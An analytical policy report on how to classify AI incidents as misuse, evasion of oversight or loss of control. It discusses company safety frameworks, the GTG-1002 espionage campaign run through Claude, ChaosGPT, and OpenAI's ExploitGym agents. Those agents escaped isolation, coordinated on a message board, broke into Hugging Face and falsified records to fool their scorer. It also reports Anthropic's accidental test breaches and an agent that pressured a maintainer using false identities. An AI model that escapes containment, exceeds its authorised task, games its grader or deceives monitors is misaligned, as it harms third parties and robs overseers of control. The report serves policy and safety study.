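In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The changes it described that month were mostly about the model rather than its users. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* has sections on securing research environments, monitoring chains of thought and alignment research.

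By mid-November 2026 OpenAI had apparently not published the new version, but it had rewritten the Model Spec, a separate document that describes how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the Model Spec now has five core values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation and harm minimisation among the others. The Model Spec needs both because a model that was only faithful to its user would also help a criminal. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully follow the new text.

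OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives the fullest account so far of what a new framework may contain. It organises safeguards by stage: research, internal use and external release. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation because it can't yet trust the model's alignment, and it believes frontier training should take place without live internet access. It tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

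This arrangement is better suited to the risk of evasion than the 2025 framework because its safeguards start well before release. OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. The company says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its standards.

### How graders scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation SaferAI, graded 12 company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 16% on identifying risks. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 47%, so most could have improved a great deal by copying their competitors.

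The grade for identifying risks covers how a company classifies known risks, how it looks for unknown ones and how it works out the ways each might cause harm. The search for unknown risks was especially weak, with most companies scoring near zero for committing to it. Their frameworks concentrate on fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. This is probably a bigger problem for evasion than for misuse, because criminals' aims are fairly well known, whereas nobody would think to list in advance that a model might break into a hospital's systems to complete a table.

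The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and OpenAI invited outsiders to look for flaws and tested their models with simulated attacks, practices that may uncover unknown risks. But Anthropic's policy specified no measures for identifying new kinds of risk before a model's release. Google DeepMind promised to keep assessing whether there were other areas of severe risk, though its framework did not describe a formal method for choosing the areas it already covered.

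Stelling and colleagues also found that safeguards against loss of control "remain vastly underdeveloped". Companies typically described research they hoped to do instead of measures they would take. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices of all 12 companies would have scored 54%.

These low scores partly measure how closely companies follow SaferAI's own idea of good risk management, because the benchmark builds on an earlier proposal by Campos and others, and Siméon Campos is also one of the graders. The graders acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a company may do more or less than it writes down.

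Stelling and colleagues had warned that vague commitments make company decisions hard to predict, and Astra is a good example. The 2025 framework mentioned safeguards against a misaligned model, but nobody reading it could have predicted a two-week pause, a monitor on every task that uses tools, and a release two days after the Critical designation.

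## An espionage campaign run largely by an AI agent

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude model write and run software. Over the next ten days it established that spies were using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic described the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and called the group behind it GTG-1002.

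Anthropic believes with "high confidence" that GTG-1002 is a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but still treats the campaign as misuse.

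### What the agent did and what people decided

The operators began by building a framework, which is software that divided each attack into small technical tasks, passed them to copies of Claude and kept track of the results. They also misled Claude about what the work was for, since Anthropic trains it to refuse this kind of request. Anthropic describes the division of labour roughly as follows, with the times taken from two of its examples:

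| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Very little | Picked the organisation |
| Scouting | Mapped the organisation's systems and looked for weaknesses | Reviewed the findings |
| Breaking in | Wrote, tested and used an attack (1–4 hours) | Approved the attack (2–10 minutes) |
| Spreading through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Authorised the use of the stolen passwords |
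| Taking data | Copied data and sorted it by intelligence value (2–6 hours) | Approved what to take (5–20 minutes) |
| Keeping records | Documented the attack | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

In its shorter summary, Anthropic puts the number of critical human decisions at perhaps four to six per hacking campaign. At the busiest times Claude made thousands of requests, often several in a second. (The company first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later.)

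Claude's results were not very reliable. It overstated its findings, claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its work. Anthropic attributes these errors to hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, and regards it as an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude was trying to deceive the operators or sabotage the attack.

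### Doubts about the account

Nearly everything publicly known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, and several security researchers objected that they couldn't check it. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, who complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses, that help other organisations find out whether the same attackers have targeted them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. Private sharing helps the recipients but doesn't let anyone else test the company's claims.

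Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks. But she pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to step in, or how reliable the results were.

Others doubted the central claim. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. The article also questions how useful the automation was, given that so few attacks succeeded, and notes that the attackers relied on existing tools that defenders can easily detect. Some critics called the report "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

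"Made up" seems too strong. CyberScoop mentions that researchers at New York University had built a similar framework earlier in 2025 and used it to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Tentler's general doubt is also harder to defend now, given GPT-6 Astra's results in OpenAI's hacking tests, though those 2026 results don't show how much Claude did a year earlier.

The better criticism is that it is unclear what the 80 to 90% measures. Anthropic's full report applies the figure to tactical work, while its summary applies it to the whole campaign. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the framework, that this was the hardest part, and that a person reviewed Claude's scouting before Claude went any further. He called the operation "not fully automatic or fully agentic", though he thought it would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. Counting the work on the framework,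 the human share must be larger than 10 to 20%, but nobody has published an estimate.

The attribution to China is also hard to assess from outside. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop work for a Chinese holiday, but this is weaker evidence because anyone could imitate such a schedule. He said he had more evidence that he could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose developer was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers and their techniques, describes only a "likely China nexus".

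### Little involvement and no instruction

The campaign was misuse regardless of these doubts, because people chose the organisations and directed Claude to obtain their secrets. That is true whether Claude did 90% of the work or 40%. Klein called it "the most autonomous misuse we've seen". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also classifies malicious actors' use of agents for cyberattacks as misuse, and lists hijacking other people's agents as another kind.

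How closely a person is involved in an agent's work is separate from whether they asked for what it did. In the hospital example, the economist could have watched every command her agent typed without understanding that it was breaking into a server, and she still would not have asked for the break-in. GTG-1002's operators would have ordered the attacks even if they had then left Claude unattended for a week. The few minutes they spent on approvals might matter under California's clause on crimes without meaningful human oversight, but they don't determine whether the attacks were misuse.

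It also doesn't matter much that Claude chose its own methods. It worked out for itself which passwords opened which systems, much as the economist's agent worked out how to enter the hospital's server. But the spies wanted Claude to find a way in, so its choices were part of what they had asked for, whereas the economist wanted a table of waiting times.

Instructions may not cover everything an agent does, however. Suppose Claude had finished with a chemical company and then attacked a hospital that nobody had mentioned. The attack would fall within its instructions if the operators had told it to attack anything useful, but it would be evasion of oversight if they had told it to keep to their list, even though the operators were spies. Anthropic describes nothing like this. A crime committed under a vague order such as "make me rich" is harder to classify, because the person who gave the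 order may or may not have expected the agent to commit one.

The campaign was not a loss of control either. Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it identified them, and the operators could presumably have stopped the campaign at any time.

### Setting an agent loose on purpose

Suppose a criminal tells an agent to earn its own money, rent its own computers and keep copying itself, then destroys his only means of stopping it. He meant to cause harm, so this is misuse. If the agent is still running a month later and nobody can shut it down, people have also lost control of it.

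Someone tried a harmless version of this in April 2023. Auto-GPT was a new open-source program that let a language model plan a task, carry out the steps and decide what to do next. VICE's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that one user set it up as "ChaosGPT" and told it to "destroy humanity". Its other goals were global dominance, causing chaos, controlling people through manipulation, and immortality. The user switched on "continuous mode", in which the program doesn't wait for approval between steps. According to The Quint, the user first saw a warning that the program might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

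ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapon and found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It asked another AI agent to research weapons, but the agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to trick the agent into ignoring its programming, failed, and went back to Google. It also decided to manipulate people on Twitter to win followers, but only within the law, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. When VICE wrote about the experiment, its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

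People never came close to losing control of ChaosGPT. It ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's own service, so OpenAI could have cut it off. The user had stopped supervising it, but he could presumably still have closed the program. The experiment is also poor evidence about what models tend to do unasked, because the user supplied all the alarming goals. It does show that somebody will give an agent such goals, even if only to make a video.

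More recent agents depend less on their owners. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the projects Conway and Moltbook as evidence of highly autonomous agents, some of which earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. It reports "credible fears" among scientists that such systems could become something like an invasive species online. An agent that pays its own bills might keep running after its owner loses interest or is arrested, although a hosting company could still switch off its computers.

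An agent would probably have to copy itself somewhere else to survive that, and whether it could is less certain. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, found only two eligible studies of autonomous replication, with conflicting results, and rated the evidence "speculative". Their review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it may well understate what an agent could do now.

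### Misuse, loss of control or both

The deliberate release of an AI agent can be classified by the first human decision involved. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists "the deliberate dissemination of uncontrolled AI agents" under malicious use, with ChaosGPT as an example. Its separate category of "rogue AIs" covers systems that become hard to control for internal reasons, such as flawed objectives or goals that drift over time.

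There is a good case for this. Treating the person who releases an agent like the spies who directed Claude keeps attention on someone the law can deter or punish. It also fits the measures that Hendrycks and colleagues propose against malicious use, such as screening customers before giving them access to dangerous models and making developers liable for what their systems do. These measures can work only before the agent is released, or by making somebody pay afterwards.

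Not everyone who releases an agent wants to hurt people. Hendrycks and colleagues mention people who believe that AI should succeed humanity, and others who might grow attached to a chatbot and demand its freedom. Someone who frees a chatbot out of affection may be dangerously reckless, but he hasn't deliberately used it to cause harm, so the release isn't misuse in the usual sense. It isn't evasion of oversight either, because the chatbot did not free itself. The release therefore fits neither category if the human decision determines the classification.

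The alternative is to let one event belong to both categories. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (May 2023), Bengio defined a potentially rogue AI as one that could behave autonomously in ways that are catastrophic for a large part of humanity. He thought the fastest route to one would be a "genocidal human" who built it on purpose, but under the same heading he also discussed armies and companies that might produce one by accident. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also includes both, separating scenarios in which somebody designed or instructed AI systems to actively undermine human control from those in which nobody did.

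Uuk and colleagues take a middle position. They accept that active loss of control can result from "deliberate design choices", but they assess only the kind that no human intended. That limit is sensible for a study but would be less so for a government's plans, because the same ability to replicate would keep an agent running whether it had escaped or somebody had released it. They also note that research on autonomous replication is useful for studying misuse.

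It seems better to let a case count as both misuse and evasion of oversight, mainly because the problem changes after someone releases the agent. Before the release, the person is the one to stop. A month later, the police may have arrested him while the agent is still running, and a government that had filed the case only under misuse could consider it closed.

Because the two categories overlap, anyone adding up cases of misuse and cases of loss of control would count the release twice, and two teams at a company might each assume that the other was handling it. Recording separately who started the agent and whether anyone can still stop it would avoid most of the confusion.

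The criminal's agent isn't evading his oversight when it keeps running without him, because he told it to. But suppose he changes his mind and finds another way to shut it down, and the agent hides from him. If he never told it to resist, an event that began as misuse now also involves evasion of oversight.

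## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had told the agents to hack only practice targets. Because no person asked for the intrusion, it was evasion of oversight rather than misuse.

### From a hacking test to a real attack

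The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into a piece of software using one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data (the "flag") to prove it. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It relied instead on isolation, which was meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. Many of the tasks seem impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of them.

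Signs of trouble had been appearing since May. During training, agents that couldn't finish their tasks had begun leaving notes for one another on an internal service. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team noticed at around that time. An alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, after the service crashed, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The company took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

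The next day an agent decided that its task was impossible and left a request for ideas where other agents could find it. The request grew into a message board, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Some agents assigned work to hundreds of others. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the rest.

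On 11 July discussion on the board turned to Hugging Face, and about 700 agents joined the attack. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand took part. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI says the agents ran commands on 41 of the units that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to one of its computer clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions.

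### Detection and disclosure

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR couldn't determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. It had worked out that the attacker was a system of autonomous agents, but not whose they were. It wondered whether the attacker was using a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. Either would have made this a case of misuse. As in the hospital example, it was impossible to tell from the logs alone whether anybody had given the order.

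Safeguards against misuse then hindered the investigation. Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. By 19 July agents had also broken into more of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and an alert about its systems that day led it to investigate. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI learned of its agents' role a week after Hugging Face had ended the attack. It stopped the test and announced their involvement on 21 July.

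### What the agents were after

OpenAI explains the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR and Redwood Research reached a slightly different conclusion, that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would mark the agents' work.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had a way to produce the right flag for any task within about four hours. But they had concluded from the research paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days looking for ways to fool that check and hoped to find clues in records of earlier tests on Hugging Face. OpenAI had never set up the check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and received full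 marks.

Under either explanation, the agents wanted a passing score, and damaging Hugging Face doesn't appear to have been an aim. One of the company's engineers told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but didn't have time to check the classifications closely. Of these agents, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for around 60%, and solutions or records for roughly 30%.

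METR's evidence from August makes it hard to believe Fortune's suggestion in July that the agents might not have thought of their actions as cheating. In their chains of thought, agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted the same problem but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. At least one agent declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Between three and six considered alerting a person, but none did.

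The agents also used deception, mostly against software. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent tried to fool the scorer by falsifying the record of something it had done, in what appear to be small trials. METR found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both companies, but it found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from people.

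These findings have large caveats. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the period they could study and could redact what they published. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. METR says it can't rule out that the model misled them.

### How the texts of July 2026 classify it

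The intrusion easily fits the Seoul ministers' description of a model that evades human oversight. The agents circumvented safeguards by escaping their isolation without being asked to, which showed both the capability and the propensity for evasion. The falsified records might count as deception, although they were meant to deceive a program. Autonomous replication fits less well, because the published accounts describe agents running commands on Hugging Face's machines, not copying themselves onto them.

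No person started the chain of requests behind the attack, so the attack as a whole was uninstructed. Many agents were arguably following instructions from other agents, though. METR mentions that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, so they may have treated another agent's request as an order.

Under the European code, the attack fits cyber offence better than loss of control. It was large and sophisticated, and the code's word "enabling" can probably cover a model that carries out an attack itself. Loss of control is harder to judge because the code mentions directing, modifying and shutting down a model, and it is unclear whether failing at one of these is enough. OpenAI failed to direct the agents, whose instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw per task, but it could shut them down and did so within about a day of the alert on 19 July.

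Most of California's SB 53 doesn't apply to the attack because the harm was too small. The attack caused no known deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests it did a billion dollars in property damage. The one provision that could still apply covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, whether or not this causes harm. Its exemption for deception tests probably doesn't cover ExploitGym, which is a hacking test.

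It is less certain that the agents deceived the right kind of target, since a scorer is arguably neither a control nor a monitor. But METR also found agents reasoning about how to fake routine health checks by OpenAI's infrastructure, which are closer to being monitors. The deception would also have to demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, so at least one well-informed person might think it met that condition. The argument that OpenAI had a duty to report is reasonable but not overwhelming.

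The event falls under two parts of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The hacking belongs under cybersecurity, which has thresholds. The agents' efforts to tamper with their own records and get around supervision fit best under "Undermining Safeguards", which has no thresholds.

It isn't obvious how to apply OpenAI's cyber thresholds to a group of agents. OpenAI wrote afterwards that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". That sounds close to its Critical level, but the company first applied that level only in September, to GPT-6 Astra. It may have thought that one victim was not enough, or that an attack by 700 cooperating agents was little evidence of what one could do.

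In OpenAI's newer framework for California and Europe, the agents would probably fall somewhere between the first two tiers for loss of control. Tier 1 assumes that someone has strongly prompted the model to deceive, which nobody had done here. But OpenAI found the agents "highly explicit" about their deceptions in their chains of thought, and their plans stayed hidden for days largely because nobody was reading the chains of thought. The agents therefore hardly seem able to evade monitoring reliably, as Tier 2 requires.

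### Whether OpenAI reported it

OpenAI apparently didn't report the intrusion to California under any of the law's four headings. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR didn't publish its evidence about deception until 16 days later, so the public case for applying the deception provision was much weaker when he spoke, though the office may have had other information.

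OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company deserves some credit for this and for disclosing the intrusion without a legal order, but it would be unwise to rely on the next company to do the same.

*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that a European Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents "bilaterally before they become public". The article is an unsigned repost, so the quotation deserves caution. An informal warning is also different from the serious-incident report that the AI Act requires.

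OpenAI later filed a formal report about another case, in which its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki to exchange messages (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). In November the Commission said that the companies had filed incident reports. These may cover Hugging Face too, but the heading used for it doesn't seem to be public. The obvious one would be a serious cybersecurity breach. The code's five-day deadline, counted from 20 July, would have expired on 25 July, so a proper report before OpenAI's public announcement would have been on time.

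A company might hesitate to file a serious incident report because it looks like a confession. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission made clear when it published its template for these reports that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### Anthropic's three breaches

Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during hacking tests. The company had reviewed more than 141,000 of its own tests, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches went back to April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

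The two companies' disclosures are easy to confuse, because in both cases a model told to hack a practice target hacked a real one. But the models had received different information about their limits:

| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, until the agents got around the block | Open by mistake |
| Instructions about limits | Use only the specified flaw | No boundaries in the prompt, which implied there was no internet access |
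| Apparent understanding | Often recognised that the attack was outside the task | Treated real systems as part of the exercise, though the reasoning in one case had flagged a problem |

Most of what Anthropic disclosed was closer to an accident than to evasion, much like the economist's agent mistaking the hospital's server for a public archive. Claude had been told something false about where it was, and a model can't easily evade a limit that nobody set. But at one point the model noticed a problem while reasoning and carried on. By then it had some reason to stop, so not everything it did was an accident.

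In law, negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. It describes the conduct of people and companies, so it can apply alongside either of the other descriptions. Somebody gave a hacking agent a live internet connection and a prompt that implied it had none. That looks careless, although a court would want to know how Anthropic had checked its setup and whether an outside contractor was involved. Anthropic's breaches seem best described as accidents that the company could probably have prevented.

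OpenAI's case is evasion, because its agents recognised a limit and went past it. It might be negligence as well.

### Who is to blame

CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes a model that "went rogue", and many other reports used the same word. "Rogue" makes the model sound like a disloyal employee and the company like one of its victims. The word is convenient for OpenAI because it leaves out the company's own role. OpenAI trained the model, told it to hack, turned off the filters, set it tasks that it couldn't complete and built the environment that failed to contain it.

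OpenAI's own findings support the objection. The company reviewed the model's training and found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating or for interfering with systems outside their task. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI hadn't meant to encourage it, but an agent that does what its training rewarded isn't rogue in the ordinary sense.

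Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI's report shows that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response. The decision on 27 June not to stop the test looks especially bad because staff already knew that agents were using the internal service to communicate.

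OpenAI's defence is only partly convincing. After the July crash, it repaired the weakness it had found and reported it to the software's developer, and the agents later got out through a different, previously unknown one. OpenAI also calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, and failing to foresee something new is more excusable. However, it says the significance of the message board wasn't apparent to the people leading its response to the crash. Another team had seen agents using one in May, but that information didn't reach the people who needed it.

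The harm was also less surprising than "first known case" suggests. A few months earlier, as the legal research institute LawAI points out, METR had reported that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. Cheating on a test is very different from hacking another company, but OpenAI was giving hacking tests to a model it had trained to be unusually persistent, so it seems foreseeable that the model would cheat by hacking.

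The objection to "rogue" is therefore a good one, but it doesn't mean policymakers should avoid a category that names the model as the source of the harm. "Evasion of oversight" describes how the harm began and leaves open who should have prevented it. If a dog gets out through a broken fence and bites someone, the dog is the source of the injury, but its owner may still have to pay damages.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has taken roughly this position. His office opened an investigation of the Hugging Face incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he said AI companies have a legal responsibility to ensure that their models "do not perpetrate or enable cyberattacks", in testing as well as in service. "Enable" describes misuse,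 where a model helps a criminal, while "perpetrate" fits a model that attacks on its own, and Bonta holds the company responsible in both cases.

He has said that developers that fail in this responsibility "can and should be held legally accountable". The investigation is meant to determine whether OpenAI failed in it, and he has not said that the company broke the law. The subpoena also covers other incidents involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and notified the organisations affected.

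Other authorities are asking similar questions. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions a Federal Trade Commission probe of OpenAI and other developers. Reports suggested the probe was likely to escalate. The European Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing in late November.

The difference between misuse and evasion could still affect what an investigator has to prove. Laws against hacking generally require that a person intended to gain access, and LawAI notes that the agents seem to have acted without express human instruction. A prosecutor might therefore have nobody to charge with the break-in itself. A negligence claim avoids this problem because it depends on whether OpenAI took reasonable care, not on whether anyone there intended the attack.

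The word "rogue" could do more harm in a lawsuit over a defective product. Saying that a model "went rogue" gives the company part of the defence Gori described, that the product left its control against its will. But nobody ordered this attack, so OpenAI can't point to a criminal as the main culprit.

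## The United States' 2026 definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued joint guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It lists ten voluntary practices for handling agents that act without instructions, and introduces the term "control incident" for significant actions that nobody told an agent to take and that breach its operator's limits or oversight. The definition excludes misuse and agents that an outsider has hijacked.

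NIST sets technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA) gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian networks. The three agencies wrote their voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although companies that only use such agents can follow them too. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA singled out unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", which most tests of hacking skill use. Johnson (2026) notes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that by October, Google and Meta had also reported models that escaped from tests and hacked real organisations.

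### Why the agencies write "super intelligence"

The full term is "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence". AI researchers usually reserve that term for a hypothetical system that outperforms people at everything, but the agencies use it to mean AI in general. On 29 September, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. The order, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, gives the new term the meaning "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law.

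Trump had told the United Nations a week earlier that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes the renaming as an attempt to improve AI's public image. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition, so the meaning could still change. The term currently requires no minimum level of intelligence, so the economist's agent could cause an SI control incident even if breaking into servers were its only skill.

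### What counts as a control incident

An action has to be "significant" to count as a control incident, but the agencies don't explain how significant. They leave severity scores to future work and ask each organisation to set its own criteria in the meantime, so two companies could count the same event differently. The definition doesn't require damage, and it covers actions during development, evaluation and use, whether or not they affect anyone outside the company. California's law counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone.

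Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026 produced an example with no known harm. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. One tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Under the American definition this would probably still be a control incident, because the agent had already gone far beyond its task. (The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the numbers say little about ordinary products.)

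"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. This excludes the hospital break-in, because a criminal orders it, whether he runs the agent himself or abuses someone else's. It also excludes the espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered, because the spies directed Claude, no matter how little they supervised it.

The wording is less clear about a user who is neither the operator nor an adversary. Suppose the economist tells the agent to ignore her company's restriction and get the missing figures wherever it can. If the company is the operator, neither the operator nor an adversary directed the break-in, so it counts as uninstructed even though she more or less asked for it. The agencies probably didn't intend this, since their main concern was training and testing, where the user and the operator usually belong to the same organisation.

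The limits that an agent breaches can be "explicit or implicit". In the three breaches that Anthropic disclosed, its prompt set no boundaries, but Anthropic obviously didn't want Claude to attack strangers, so there was an implicit limit. It is harder to say whether the attacks were uninstructed, because Claude had orders to hack and mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. Under one of the practices, operators should tell agents clearly what the task includes and what they must not do, which would prevent some of these arguments.

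The definition covers limits on the task as well as human oversight, so it is wider than the Seoul ministers' description of evasion. An agent that should only compare prices but places an order has exceeded its task, even if its supervisor is watching. The agent does not have to know that it is crossing a limit. If the economist's agent mistook the hospital's server for a public archive, the break-in could still be a control incident. This is sensible in a document about emergencies, since a company should stop the agent before trying to work out what it understood.

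### Near misses and cybersecurity incidents

A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created an imminent or "reasonably foreseeable" risk of one. If the economist's agent tries forty times to get around its restriction and the restriction holds, the company has had a near miss. The company may also have had one if the agent did nothing but an engineer discovers during a test that the sandbox has been connected to the internet all along. The agencies include near misses because they can expose weak controls before anyone gets hurt.

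The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both. The break-in that no one requested is a control incident for the economist's company and a cybersecurity incident for the hospital, whereas the ordered break-in is only a cybersecurity incident. Some control incidents involve no hacking, such as when an agent moves a robot arm or transfers money without permission.

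Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents overlap. The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which NIST, NSA and CISA quote in a footnote, includes violations of "security policies" and "acceptable use policies", so an agent that breaks its own company's security policy may cause a cybersecurity incident without attacking anyone else. This could affect a company's legal duties, because companies must report some cybersecurity incidents but do not have to report control incidents.

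### Hijacked and backdoored agents

Suppose the economist's agent finds the published figures incomplete and breaks into the hospital's server. This is a control incident because nobody directed the agent to break in.

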